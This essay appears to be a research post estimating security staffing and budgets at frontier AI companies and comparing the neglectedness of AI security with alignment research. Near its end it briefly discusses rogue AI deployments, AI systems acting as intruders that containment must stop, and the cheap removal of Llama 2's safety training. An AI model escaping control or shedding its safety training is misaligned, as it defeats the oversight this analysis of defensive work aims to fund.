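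Both choices make sense for someone trying to limit capabilities research, but they are a serious problem for someone counting alignment research, because they exclude work with mixed effects and give almost no weight to theory or to small experiments that need a lot of thought. To help funders, a company could report mixed work separately and publish how its researchers divide their time as well as how it divides its chips.

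## Why security budgets at AI companies are hard to count

Anthropic's compute figures give outsiders a rough idea of what one company spends on safety research. They are little help in estimating security spending, because guards, access controls and network monitoring need few AI chips. Public information about security staffing at frontier companies comes mostly from passing remarks, most of them about Anthropic.

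### Remarks about staff

In 2022 Anthropic's security team consisted of two part-time people, one of whom was Jeffrey Ladish, now executive director of Palisade Research. He recalled this in a February 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, and said the team had since grown to a few dozen people and was due to double soon. Ladish had left Anthropic in 2022, so he was describing the larger team as an outsider.

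In late 2023, when Anthropic had roughly 300 employees, its chief information security officer, Jason Clinton, told VentureBeat that he spent "almost half" of his time thinking about how to protect the file that held the model weights. He led a "small team" that covered everything from data security to the security of buildings. How he divided his own time doesn't show what share of the security budget went to weights. Clinton said that weights received more security resources than anything else, but the largest of many tasks could still take only a quarter of the staff.

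In an earlier version of its safety policy, Anthropic estimated that its ASL-3 security standard, which is meant to stop most attackers from stealing model weights, would require roughly 5% to 10% of employees to work on security and related tasks. Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024, so that would have been 47 to 94 people. If Ladish's "few dozen" means 24 to 48, doubling it gives 48 to 96. The two ranges are nearly the same, although neither source shows that Anthropic hired that many people. The same percentages of the 5,300 employees it had in September 2026 would be 265 to 530 people.

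Applying those percentages to other companies would be risky. The statements that VentureBeat collected from Anthropic's rivals contain no numbers. OpenAI said in October 2023 that it was continuing to invest in cybersecurity and in safeguards against insiders, and Meta had promised that only people whose jobs required it would see its unreleased weights. Anthropic's staff figures are poor, and a total for the industry would need figures at least as good from OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI.

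### Engineers without the title

Some people who do security work at an AI company aren't on its security team. Anthropic's post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) describes a company-wide push that began in early April. The security team had concluded that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences, partly because the new Mythos model was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers also left model training temporarily to work on safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features.

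The 150 people were on loan, not new security staff, and most teams had met the conditions for returning to their old work by early summer. If all 150 worked on the push full time from the start of April to the end of June, they contributed about 38 FTEs over the year. Some of that time went to reliability and privacy. If a third went to security, the security contribution was about 13 FTEs, or less if teams left early.

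Even 13 FTEs would be substantial compared with Chaver's estimate of 40 to 60 for the whole AI infrastructure shortlist, but a list of security staff would have included none of these engineers. Their salaries might not appear in a security budget either, if their usual departments kept paying them. Anthropic also postponed features for the push and may have lost more from the delay than it spent on the salaries, but no accountant would record that loss as security spending.

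The work included cutting the number of people and programs with standing access to model weights or customer data, blocking outbound traffic from computing clusters by default, and retiring old infrastructure. An engineer who retires an old internal service may think of it as tidying up, although it also removes a way in for an attacker. Even the engineer's manager has to use judgement to decide whether such work counts as security.

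### Secrecy

The need for secrecy keeps some security staff out of headcounts, and it applies to budgets too. Anthropic redacts its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of its safety and security goals, partly to avoid telling attackers too much about its current defences. It kept its October 2024 description of planned ASL-3 controls general for the same reason.

A detailed security budget could help an attacker a lot. If it showed that a company had 40 people watching its network and two looking for disloyal employees, a foreign intelligence service would have a reason to recruit an employee. A sudden cut in one team would also show where defences were getting weaker. A single total for the whole company would reveal much less, especially if the company rounded it and published it a year late. An attacker who learned that Anthropic had 300 security staff instead of 400 would learn little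 about which defences were weak.

Secrecy therefore better explains why companies don't publish a breakdown of their security budgets than why they don't publish a total. Companies may have other reasons to keep quiet, such as not wanting customers to see that a rival spends more. Many people also have access to the information already, since Anthropic shares the unredacted roadmap with all its full-time employees, its board and the trust that helps govern the company. The independent evaluators that Anthropic has promised to embed could check security staffing and publish a range, without publishing anything about particular teams.

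### Joint costs

Even if a company published its whole security budget, it would be hard to tell how much of it protects model weights, because many controls protect other things too. The October 2024 list of ASL-3 controls in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has 17 kinds of control, and only four of the descriptions mention weights. Those four cover research tools that don't expose the weights, approval by several people before anyone gets access, monitoring of that access, and decoys that include fake weights. The other 13 include keeping laptops up to date, scanning outside software for known flaws and sweeping offices for listening devices, which protect source code, customer data and payroll data as well as weights.

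Accountants call the cost of something that serves several purposes at once a joint cost. Suppose that a company pays $10 million a year for a system that controls who can open which files. A system for customer data alone would cost $8 million, and one for weights alone would cost $7 million. Sharing one system therefore saves $5 million, and there are several reasonable ways to work out how much of the $10 million belongs to weights:

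| Method | Cost assigned to weights | Cost assigned to customer data |
|---|---|---|
| Extra cost of adding this asset to a system that already protects the other | $2 million | $3 million |
| Cost of a separate system, minus half the saving | $4.5 million | $5.5 million |
| Shared cost divided in proportion to the costs of separate systems | $4.7 million | $5.3 million |
| Full cost of a separate system | $7 million | $8 million |

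Only the two middle methods add up to the $10 million the company pays. The extra-cost method leaves $5 million unassigned, and the separate-system method counts $5 million twice.

Each method suits a different purpose. The $2 million figure is what a company would save by leaving its weights unprotected, and the $7 million figure is what a start-up with weights but no customers would need to budget. Adding up spending across assets or companies requires one of the middle methods, in which the split is a convention. Two careful analysts with full access to the accounts could therefore report figures for weight security that differ by a factor of more than three.

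Security and alignment share costs too. One of Anthropic's goals for January 2027 is to keep central records of all its critical AI development work and have AI search them for problems. The company wants this system to catch thieves and saboteurs, as well as models that depart from the principles it trains them on. The system's full cost could appear in both a security budget and an alignment budget, so adding the two would count it twice.

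### Security that someone else pays for

AI companies rent much of their computing power from cloud providers, which guard the buildings, vet the people who work there and maintain the machines. The customer pays for this as part of the price of computing. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by thezvi, quotes the Wall Street Journal as reporting that Anthropic owes about $450 billion under cloud agreements over the next seven to ten years, including $111 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $31 billion to Microsoft. A wider New York Times tally, cited in The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026), puts agreements for computing power, chips and data centres at up to $807 billion.

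Even a small share of such contracts spent on security would be a large sum. If 1% of Anthropic's $8.95 billion in compute and infrastructure expenses for the first half of 2026 paid for the providers' security, that would be about $90 million, enough to employ 360 people for those six months at $500,000 a year each. The 1% is only an illustration, because cloud bills don't usually list costs such as guards separately.

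A company's security budget is also hard to compare over time because the company may switch between buying protection from a cloud provider and employing its own guards. In October 2026 Anthropic added goals for the physical security of data centres because it is building more of its own. When it hires guards for a new site, its security budget will go up, but some of the increase will replace protection it used to buy from a cloud provider. A company that moved from its own data centres to a cloud provider's could appear to cut security even if the provider's guards had simply replaced its own.

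Partners and suppliers also pay for some security. OpenAI said in 2023 that its unreleased weights stayed within OpenAI and Microsoft, so Microsoft's staff were helping to protect them. Security also depends on contractors. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, recounts a reported breach in April in which unauthorised users reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through access Anthropic had given a contractor. After separate incidents in an outside company's test environment, Anthropic asked organisations that test its unreleased models with weaker safeguards to use sealed environments and monitor each test as it runs. Those organisations will pay at least part of the cost.

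AI security spending is even harder to count at Google, because the security teams that protect its frontier models also protect search, email and a cloud business. Imagine a parent company with 3,000 security staff, whose AI division has 5% of the employees, 20% of the computers and 1% of the revenue. Allocating the security staff by share of employees would assign 150 of them to AI, by computers 600, and by revenue 30. Studying their jobs more closely wouldn't show which figure is right, because most of them protect the whole company. Counting only staff with "AI" in their job titles would give an even lower number, and would make the division look badly protected when it might be safer than a start-up with a dedicated team.

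### What US securities rules require

Alphabet (Google's parent) and Meta are listed in the United States, and Anthropic has applied to list its shares on Nasdaq, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Under US Securities and Exchange Commission rules adopted in July 2023, a listed company must report a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, which roughly means that a reasonable investor would consider it important. Its annual report must describe how it manages material cyber risks, how its board oversees them, and which managers are responsible and what expertise they have.

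The rules don't require companies to disclose how much they spend on security or how many security staff they employ. An incident report has to cover any material effect on the company's finances, so it may include a dollar figure, but that figure is the cost of a breach, not the amount spent on preventing one. A company can comply fully by describing a risk committee, a qualified security chief and regular outside tests, without revealing to investors whether it employs 50 security staff or 500.

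Companies do have to warn investors about serious risks. Nearly a third of Anthropic's 335-page prospectus concerns risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The prospectus warns of state attacks, insiders, and people who might get hired under a false identity. Such warnings help show which attackers a company takes seriously, but they are a poor guide to how much effort it puts into stopping them, because lawyers have good reason to list a threat whether the company spends a lot on it or almost nothing.

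### Adverts, profiles and benchmarks

Without a published figure, an outsider might count job adverts, but adverts that mention security can be for other kinds of work. OECD's *Anthropic Hires AI Safety Experts to Prevent Catastrophic Misuse* (July 2026), an AI-generated summary in a database of AI incidents, reported that Anthropic was hiring 32 specialists in "AI safety and security". The summary describes the jobs as preventing people from using Claude for weapons, explosives, cybercrime and fraud. This is work on misuse, which doesn't have to involve protecting model weights.

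Job adverts also measure how many people a company wants to hire, not how many it has. Some openings replace people who left. One advert may lead to several hires, or stay up for a year and lead to none. A company that has just finished building a large security team might have no adverts, and so appear to neglect security.

Professional profiles on sites such as LinkedIn are closer to a count of staff. But security staff have good reasons to keep their profiles vague, since attackers could use them to find people who can approve access to weights, then bribe or trick them. Searching for "AI security" would also miss many staff with full profiles. Clinton told VentureBeat that there were no AI security experts to hire, so he looked for the best security engineers who were willing to learn. Their profiles would probably list ordinary security jobs at banks and software companies. The product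 engineers whom Anthropic reassigned in April would still have appeared as product engineers.

A third approach uses industry benchmarks. Surveys often find that security makes up about a tenth of ordinary companies' technology spending. A tenth of the $7.33 billion that Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in 2025 is $733 million. If all of that went on staff at $500,000 each, it would pay for nearly 1,500 people, most of a workforce that probably numbered around 2,000 that September. The benchmark must be badly wrong for a company of this kind.

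Estimating an AI company's security budget as a share of its technology spending is difficult because most of that spending goes to chips. At a bank, technology spending pays for laptops, databases and thousands of separate programs, each of which needs protecting, so security costs tend to grow with the total. An AI company can double its spending by renting twice as many identical chips in the same guarded building, which doesn't take twice as many guards or engineers. Leaving out chips would help, but it could make the estimate too low, because few of the companies surveyed to calculate the usual share have to worry about being a top target for a foreign intelligence service. For a frontier company, a share of employees, like the 5% to 10% in Anthropic's earlier policy, seems a more sensible starting point.

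### Three counts of the same company

Even a company that knew exactly what each employee did could honestly give several different counts of its security staff. The table shows an invented company with 200 security staff. The second column of numbers divides people's time according to what they protect. The last column includes only model-weight security work that the company would not pay for if it cared solely about profit.

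| Team | All security staff | FTEs attributable to protecting weights | FTEs additional to what commerce would pay for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office systems and customer accounts | 60 | 6 | 0 |
| Cloud and network security | 50 | 20 | 2 |
| Access control and insider threats | 40 | 20 | 4 |
| Detecting and responding to attacks | 30 | 12 | 2 |
| Dedicated weight protection | 20 | 20 | 12 |
| Total | 200 | 78 | 20 |

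The figure of 200 is useful for judging how large the company's security operation is, or how many engineers it has hired from a limited pool. It is little help in estimating how many people protect model weights, because a company with many business customers could need 200 people just to protect customer data.

The right figure for the amount of work that now goes into protecting weights is 78. It is also the most comparable to a count of alignment researchers, since both measure how much labour a problem receives, whatever the employer's motive. But it depends on how the company divides its joint costs, and another reasonable method might give 50 or 100.

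The 20 is the amount of protection that exists only because the company, or someone putting pressure on it, cares about harm that wouldn't reduce its profits. A regulator who wants to know what companies would do if left alone should subtract the 20 from the 78, which leaves the 58 that would be there anyway.

Additional spending is the hardest of the three to measure, because it depends on what the company would have done if it had different aims. Statements of motive help only a little. Clinton said that Anthropic worried much more about dangerous people getting hold of its technology than about losing valuable intellectual property, but few companies would have neither worry, and the same security measures address both. The push in April 2026 is just as hard to classify. Pausing new features to improve security meant giving up something of commercial value, which suggests that some of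 the spending was additional. But the company was also protecting its most valuable product from attackers, and a business interested only in profit might have done the same.

Ladish thinks commercial incentives might be enough to get companies to SL3, and some of them to SL4, but not to SL5, the level meant to stop the most capable states. If he is right, most security spending beyond what those incentives would produce would go to the measures that separate SL5 from the levels below it, and a company that hasn't started on those measures may have very little of this additional spending.

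The line between commercial and additional spending also moves as companies grow. Suppose the invented company's revenue triples, so that losing its weights would cost it far more. It might then pay for 70 of the 78 FTEs on commercial grounds. Additional spending would fall from 20 FTEs to 8, even though the same people were doing the same work and the weights were as safe as before.

### Estimating what SL5 would take

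Another approach is to estimate how much security the most capable AI systems need, regardless of current budgets. Ladish guessed that reaching SL5 would take about a third of the total budget of an AI company or division, but said he didn't have a well-calibrated estimate. Anthropic's operating expenses for 2025 were $12.65 billion. Moving a third of that from other work to security would have shifted $4.2 billion. If the company had kept all its other spending and added enough security to make up a third of the new total, the added security would have cost $6.3 billion.

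Neither figure is a forecast. Ladish was speaking in early 2024, when AI companies were much smaller, and there is no obvious reason for SL5 to keep costing a third of the budget as they grow. Some costs, such as designing a secure chip or a new way to isolate a network, are about the same for large and small companies, while others, such as guarding data centres, rise with the number of sites. The share could therefore have fallen well below a third by now, though the dollar amount would still be very large.

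Money may not be the main constraint. Ladish said RAND's work suggested that some of the research and development needed for SL5 might take up to five years, though he hoped a good plan could shorten this. Doubling first-year spending would not necessarily halve the time, because companies would have to design, build and test new hardware in sequence. *Closing the AI Security Gap* argues that frontier companies and the people they have made rich should pay for more of this research, but it doesn't estimate the cost.

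The largest cost may be slower research. Under very strict security, researchers might work on a network with no internet connection, ask permission to move a file and wait for someone to check their code. If this made 1,000 researchers who cost $1 million a year each 10% less productive, the company would lose $100 million worth of work a year, and none of that would show up as security spending.

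Anthropic has started to measure how much extreme security would reduce its productivity. It planned to mock up its main research work under such security by May 2026, but postponed this to September so that the people involved could help with general hardening. It then doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototypes and run workloads in them to test the loss of productivity, though it had put less effort into matching physical security. Its roadmap doesn't include the results. Publishing even a range for the loss would probably improve estimates of the cost of SL5 more than another count of security staff.

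A shortfall against SL5 is different from a low budget. A company could spend $1 billion a year on security and still be unable to stop a determined state, because the technology it needs doesn't exist. A small company might spend $2 million and have no serious shortfall, if its models were no better than ones anyone can download. The shortfall depends on the attacker, the value of the target and what security engineers know how to build. A funder who knows that a company falls short still can't tell whether more money would help, since the next million dollars might pay for a useful prototype or for more staff with nothing new to install.

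The limited evidence suggests that staffing and protection can grow at quite different rates. In February 2024, Ladish's informed guess was that most frontier companies were between SL2 and SL3. *Closing the AI Security Gap* put them at roughly SL3 in 2026, with a few measures, such as allowing only approved programs to run, closer to SL4. If Anthropic now has roughly 265 to 530 security staff, its team has grown at least fivefold since February 2024, while the industry has moved up by about one level at most. Much of the extra work must have gone into protecting a company that had become many times larger.

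## Turning the counts into a neglectedness ratio

Nobody outside the AI companies knows how many people secure their models, so this ratio relies on public counts. The corrected 2025 count has 604 FTEs in technical AI safety, and the midpoint of Chaver's range for AI infrastructure security is 50, which gives a ratio of about 12 to 1. (The total of 620 first published in 2025 gives 12.4 instead of 12.1.) The ratio matters to a funder only if it shows that the next person or dollar would do more good in the smaller field, which requires a formula and several assumptions.

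### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Holden Karnofsky proposed comparing problems by their importance, tractability and neglectedness around 2013, at the grantmaking project that became Open Philanthropy. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* turns this into a calculation, developed with staff at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. It calls importance "scale" and tractability "solvability", and defines each factor as a ratio:

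| Factor | Ratio |
|---|---|
| Importance | Good done ÷ percentage of the problem solved |
| Tractability | Percentage of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources |
| Neglectedness | Percentage increase in resources ÷ extra person or dollar |

When importance, tractability and neglectedness are multiplied, the percentages cancel and leave the good done per extra person or dollar. Neglectedness here is 1/R, where R is the resources a problem already has. One more FTE is a 2% increase for a field of 50 but only a 0.17% increase for a field of 604, so security is about 12 times as neglected. If the two problems were equally important and tractable, the next person would do about 12 times as much good in security.

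### How fast returns diminish

Equal tractability is a stronger condition than it sounds, because it implies a particular pattern of diminishing returns. Let P be the share of a problem that R units of resources solve, and suppose that returns are logarithmic:

P = a + k ln R

Here a and k are constants. Each doubling of resources then solves the same extra share of the problem, whether the field grows from 10 people to 20 or from 1,000 to 2,000. The share that one more unit solves is the derivative of P, which is k/R. Multiplying by importance, S, gives the value of one more unit:

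V = S × k / R

This is the usual rule, in which the value of an extra person is inversely proportional to the number already in the field. Under the table's definition, tractability is k, which stays constant as the field grows.

The best-known argument for logarithmic returns is Cotton-Barratt's *The law of logarithmic returns* (2015). It applies to fields with many different one-off problems, where people tend to solve the ones that need the fewest resources first. If resources grow exponentially and returns are logarithmic, progress should be steady over time. The number of new drugs approved in the United States has risen roughly in a straight line while spending rose exponentially. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher had earlier found the same pattern in counts of first-rate scientific discoveries.

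Cotton-Barratt calls this a law only in the sense that Moore's law is one, and expects it to fail at the very start and very end of a field. He cites Roland Wagner-Döbler, who compared the number of first-rate contributors to a field with its total number of contributors, and found a logarithmic relationship in mature fields but one closer to a square root in new ones. It is unclear how well the number of first-rate contributors measures progress. Still, frontier AI security is much closer to a new field than a mature one, so the square root deserves at least as much attention as the logarithm.

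A more general formula covers both cases:

V = S × k / R^η

The exponent η (eta) measures how quickly the value of an extra person falls as a field grows. If the number of people rises by 1%, the value of the next person falls by about η%. If S, k and η are the same in both fields, the next person in security is worth (604/50)^η times as much as the next person in technical safety.

| η | Total progress as the field grows | Value of the next person in security, relative to technical safety |
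|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | Speeds up | 0.3 |
| 0 | Rises in a straight line | 1 |
| 0.5 | Rises with the square root of resources | 3.5 |
| 1 | Rises with the logarithm of resources | 12 |
| 1.5 | Levels off towards a ceiling | 42 |

Every row uses the same two headcounts, yet the answer ranges from 0.3 to 42. Nobody has measured η for either field. Anyone who concludes that security is 12 times as good a place to work because it is 12 times as neglected is assuming, often without realising it, that η is 1.

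### The ratio under different counts

The headcounts are as disputable as η, so the next table varies both sides of the comparison, with every count in FTEs. Chaver's full table, which includes red-teaming and the defence of society, has 783 to 990 contributors, or 261 to 495 FTEs at her rate of a third to a half of an FTE per contributor. Another row adds 500 security staff at AI companies to the shortlist. The 500 is purely an assumption, though Anthropic alone might now employ that many if the share of staff given in its earlier safety policy still applies.

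The safety count in the right-hand columns also excludes 100 FTEs at evaluation organisations and 21 at AI security firms. The remaining 483 FTEs are closer to a count of alignment researchers.

| What counts as security | Security FTEs | 604 safety FTEs, η = 1 | 604 safety FTEs, η = 0.5 | 483 safety FTEs, η = 1 | 483 safety FTEs, η = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortlist only | 50 | 12.1 | 3.5 | 9.7 | 3.1 |
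| Chaver's full table, a third of an FTE each | 261 | 2.3 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| Chaver's full table, half an FTE each | 495 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Shortlist plus 500 company staff | 550 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The ratio depends much more on the security count than on the safety count. Removing the evaluators and security firms from the safety count lowers the top ratio from 12.1 to 9.7, but a wider definition of security can remove the difference between the two counts altogether. This is partly because the security count is so small. Finding another 50 people doing relevant security work, perhaps in one company's security team, would halve the ratio from 12 to 6, while another 50 safety researchers would raise it only to 13.

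The last row's comparison is uneven because it adds uncounted company staff only to the security total. Doubling the 2025 count's figure for safety researchers at the same companies would raise the ratio to 1.3. The row also counts the 500 security staff in full. If only 200 FTEs of their work protected models, the security total would be 250 and the ratio would be 2.4 with the original safety count. Counting only additional spending would shrink the security total further.

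### Matching the count to the problem

Changing who is counted also changes the problem being assessed. 80,000 Hours advises assessing scale and neglectedness together, using the same definition of the problem, and warns that narrow problems tend to look better than broad ones. Suppose a field of 600 people splits into ten equal areas of 60. Each area is ten times as neglected as the whole field, but solving it does only a tenth as much good, so under logarithmic returns an extra person adds the same value. Combining one area's headcount with the whole field's importance would make that area look ten times better than it is.

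The comparison between the first and third rows of the table has this problem. Counting watermarking and the defence of power grids as security adds hundreds of people, but it also adds harms unrelated to the theft of model weights. The lower ratio for the whole table therefore covers a broader set of harms and should be paired with a different estimate of importance.

Dividing the shortlist further produces absurd results. Chaver's midpoint for rogue deployments is three contributors, or 1 to 1.5 FTEs at her rate, and dividing 604 by that gives a ratio of roughly 400 to 600. Few people would believe that a new engineer does 400 times as much good there as in alignment research. 80,000 Hours avoids such results by assuming that every problem receives at least $1 million a year unless a comprehensive search shows otherwise, because someone is usually working on even obscure problems. In its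 scoring system, $1 million is equivalent to ten full-time staff, so applying that minimum to rogue deployments would cut the ratio to about 60.

### Checking heads against dollars

Spending provides a check on the headcount. Coefficient Giving committed $351 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2025. That is about $580,000 per FTE with a headcount of 604, or $570,000 with the original count of 620. The 80,000 Hours scoring system implies $100,000 per full-time worker, since it rates a field with $100 million a year as equally crowded as one with 1,000 full-time staff.

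The real discrepancy is even larger, because grants don't pay for everyone in the 604, which includes 90 people at AI companies and 50 at the UK's AI Security Institute. Without them, one funder's commitments alone come to about $760,000 per remaining FTE.

Multi-year awards account for some of this. If grantees spend half of each year's awards in that year and half in the next, they would have spent about $260 million in 2025, or $560,000 for each of the 464 people. That total is half of the $351 million awarded in 2025 and half of the $168 million awarded in 2024. Fieldbuilding also accounts for some, because it pays for courses, events and students who may not appear in a count of researchers. Coefficient Giving hasn't published fieldbuilding's share of its awards, but if it were a third, the figure would fall to about $370,000 per person.

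The costs of a growing research group could plausibly explain the rest. FAR.AI had over $30 million in commitments in 2025 and planned to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30. That is about $1 million per researcher, but the money would also cover other expenses, including a new technical governance team, at least 20 fellows a year and a third annual workshop, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*. Computing and pay also raise the cost of each researcher. Resolution, which received its grant in 2026, plans to spend on chips and on AI models that help with proofs, and offers salaries well above those at universities and other non-profits.

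Staff missing from the count could also explain some of the gap. UK AISI received more than 800 applications for its alignment grants, from 466 institutions in 42 countries, while the 2025 count lists fewer than 70 active organisations. Applications can't be converted directly into FTEs, and many applicants may have wanted the money to start alignment work. But very likely, at least some of the institutions outside the count already employed people doing that work.

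At $300,000 per FTE, the figure a 2017 review used for a company researcher, $351 million would pay for 1,170 people for a year. Using 1,170 as the safety count would raise the ratio to 23, but this is an extreme case because it leaves no money for fieldbuilding and assumes that grantees spend every award within a year. With the allowances above for both, the money would pay for about 580 people, only about 110 more than the count includes outside the companies and the institute. Dollars per head therefore can't show whether the count is nearly right or far too low.

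Comparing spending is no more precise. If security received 2% to 20% of Coefficient Giving's 2025 commitments, as its grant records loosely suggest, the rest of the portfolio received 4 to 49 times as much. That range includes the ratio of 12, but it also includes almost any other ratio that people have seriously proposed.

### Returns that rise before they fall

Even if the counts were perfect, the next person might accomplish less in a small field than in a large one. The essay *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* questions whether returns in charitable work diminish as reliably as people assume. In a competitive market, a firm with increasing returns can expand, cut its prices and take customers from its rivals, so firms tend to grow until their returns stop rising. A research field with increasing returns has no such mechanism and could stay too small for years, because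 few donors could tell that its returns were increasing and fewer would fund its expansion.

Some goals also have thresholds. In a discussion of the essay, its author gave the example of passing a law, where extra votes achieve nothing until there is a majority. Protecting model weights may be a little like this, since a spy who can't get through the network could still bribe an employee. The last of several defences could then add more than the first. With η at −0.5, the next person in security would do less than a third as much good as the next person in alignment.

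80,000 Hours replies that diminishing returns are the norm, and that increasing returns are more likely within an organisation than across a whole problem. It thinks increasing returns might occur in very small areas, but is unsure even about that, because the first people to work on a problem also learn whether it is worth pursuing, and that information is most valuable when nobody has tried.

Whether research shows diminishing returns depends on whether progress is measured in percentage or absolute terms. One commenter on the essay cited findings that it takes more and more researchers to keep up the same rate of progress. The author replied with figures on computer chips. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip now takes 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s, but each doubling adds about a million times as many transistors, so each researcher adds far more transistors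 than before.

For security, the natural measure is the chance that a theft or sabotage succeeds. That chance can't fall below zero, so returns must diminish eventually. But a field of 50 people spread over five problems quite possibly hasn't reached that point.

### Fields that are small because they are hard

Other funders may also know something an outsider doesn't. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* describes an extreme case in which all donors have the same values, know the facts and give wherever the next dollar does the most good. They would move money between causes until every funded cause had the same marginal value. Unfunded causes would be the worst, since no donor would have found them worth funding. Choosing a cause because it was neglected would then be useless or harmful.

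Real donors are less well informed, but the argument still applies in part. Suppose alignment has 12 times as many people as security because it is four times as promising, and the other factor of three is an accident of history. Under logarithmic returns, the next person in security would then do three times as much good as the next person in alignment, not the 12 times that headcount alone would suggest. If alignment were 12 times as promising, the next person would do equal good in either field.

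80,000 Hours accepts that neglectedness is a good sign only when people neglect a problem for bad reasons. Its example is ageing, which causes almost two-thirds of the world's ill health but has very few research institutes devoted to its causes. Many scientists think the problem is very hard, which is a reason to stay away. But 80,000 Hours also thinks society is far from efficient at doing good, so neglect is usually a good sign, other things being equal.

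The essay's remedy is to look for a cause of neglect that is unrelated to how much good the work would do, such as a problem harming people whom most funders don't value much. The work on rogue AI in Chaver's shortlist may qualify. Chaver thinks that people outside the AI safety community are highly unlikely to take it up, and that it is somewhat outside what policymakers consider reasonable to discuss. The field could therefore be small because the subject is unfashionable, not because the work is especially hard. Protection against the most capable states is a less clear case, because experts disagree about whether anyone can achieve it.

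### Indirect and future effort

A count of today's specialists also omits people who help solve a problem while aiming at something else. 80,000 Hours thinks most progress on ageing, for example, probably comes from general biomedical research. It usually counts only direct effort under neglectedness, then gives the problem a lower tractability score, because doubling a small direct effort adds little when most of the work happens elsewhere.

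Treating all of the assumed 500 company security staff as indirect effort leaves 50 direct FTEs, so security still looks 12.1 times as neglected as technical safety. But those 50 are only one-eleventh of the total of 550, so under logarithmic returns an extra 1% of direct effort solves only one-eleventh as much as it would if those 50 were the only staff. Multiplying 12.1 by 1/11 gives 1.1, the same as including the 500 in the neglectedness headcount. Either method works, but it is a mistake to leave company staff out of the headcount and then ignore them when judging tractability.

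Future effort is harder to account for. In 80,000 Hours' *Why the problem you work on is the biggest driver*, neglectedness means how much effort others *will* invest in a problem. Suppose that technical safety keeps growing by 21% a year, while security doubles every year from 50 FTEs. After three years they would have about 1,070 and 400 FTEs, a ratio of 2.7. An engineer planning a 20-year career should care more about that projected ratio than about today's. Someone choosing what to do this year might not, especially if models worth stealing will be built before the new staff are hired.

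Early work can also be worth more because others will build on it. Coefficient Giving expects more philanthropic money to enter AI safety and argues that money is worth more now than in two years because organisations need time to hire and plan. This is a reason to discount future resources somewhat, but not to ignore them. If others would have built the same defences in 2028, building them in 2026 adds two years of protection, and a researcher who claims the full value of the defences overstates their contribution.

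### A stand-in for marginal value

*Against neglectedness* objects that the 80,000 Hours definitions give neglectedness too much weight. *Evaluation Frameworks* argues that importance, tractability and neglectedness are together only a proxy for what a donor cares about, the marginal impact of a gift.

The three ratios multiply to the right answer if each is correct, so no evidence could refute the formula itself. Errors come from estimating the factors separately. In the 80,000 Hours version, neglectedness is 1/R even if returns don't diminish at all, so any correction has to go into tractability. With η at 0.5, for instance, tractability is 3.5 times as high in the field of 604 as in the field of 50, which cancels much of the factor of 12 in neglectedness. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* observes that 80,000 Hours gave nearly the same tractability score to every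 problem it assessed. If those scores are too uniform, the formula will overrate small fields.

The framework's defenders can reply that its parts are often easier to estimate than the whole. For example, it is easier to count the people working on malaria and on cancer than to calculate the value of one more researcher in each. *Understanding and evaluating EA's cause prioritisation*, an essay on effective altruism's methods, quotes a description of the framework as "simply a heuristic" that may miss outstanding opportunities in causes that score badly. As a heuristic, it can suggest which fields to look at before anyone has studied individual projects.

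This defence is weaker for AI security than for most problems, because the headcount is one of the hardest things to estimate. A funder with two proposals might learn more by asking what each team would build with another $1 million, who would use it, and whether someone else would build it anyway. Those questions also take judgement, but a funder can answer them without knowing how many security engineers Google employs.

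## How the estimates are used to argue for moving people and money to security

Chaver acknowledges that her case for AI infrastructure security consists of "mostly neglectedness arguments". She estimates how few people do the work and concludes that more of them should. A low headcount can't establish that by itself. Written out in full, the argument is roughly this:

1. Securing frontier AI matters about as much as aligning it.
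2. Far fewer people work on securing it.
3. Extra people would help, and making the field 10% larger would achieve about as much in security as in alignment.
4. The next person or dollar should therefore go to security.

The counts support only premise 2, and less firmly than a ratio of 12 to 1 suggests, because they leave out most company security staff. The conclusion also requires that security matter as much as alignment, which depends on how much harm a theft or an escape could do, and that extra people would help, which depends on what engineers know how to build.

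### Does security matter as much?

The argument that security matters predates the headcounts. By 2019, Zabel and Muehlhauser, who worked on catastrophic risks at Open Philanthropy, were suggesting information security as a career for people who wanted to reduce those risks. In 80,000 Hours' *15 expert takes on infosec in the age of AI* (2025), Holden Karnofsky discusses why humanity's future could depend on information security.

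Jeffrey Ladish argues more concretely that theft can undo alignment. His group removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2, whose weights anyone could download, for a few hundred dollars. He also expects thieves to be less careful than the developers they steal from, and many alignment plans depend on a careful developer. OpenAI, for example, once planned to have human-level AI systems do alignment research, but a thief could use the same systems to build more capable ones. A commenter on Ladish and Heim's *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future* argues more broadly that many alignment strategies are no longer available if nobody can secure the development of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most intellectual work).

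On this view the two fields are complements, because each is worth more when the other succeeds. In a very simple model, things go well only if developers both align an AI system and keep it secure. If the chance that they align it is *a* and the chance that they keep it secure is *s*, the chance of success is *a* × *s*. When *a* is 20% and *s* is 60%, that chance is 12%. Raising *s* by one percentage point adds 0.2 points, while raising *a* by one point adds 0.6. Work is worth more in the field with the lower chance of success, and a headcount doesn't show which field that is.

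The relationship reverses when the intruder is the AI system itself, because security then partly substitutes for alignment and is worth more if alignment fails. Chaver thinks her shortlist matters most if AI becomes dangerous before anyone has solved alignment. Someone who is pessimistic about alignment should therefore care more about containing rogue AI, and perhaps less about a theft that turns a safe model into an unsafe one, a difference that is lost in a single score for the importance of "security".

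### Adding people or taking them from alignment

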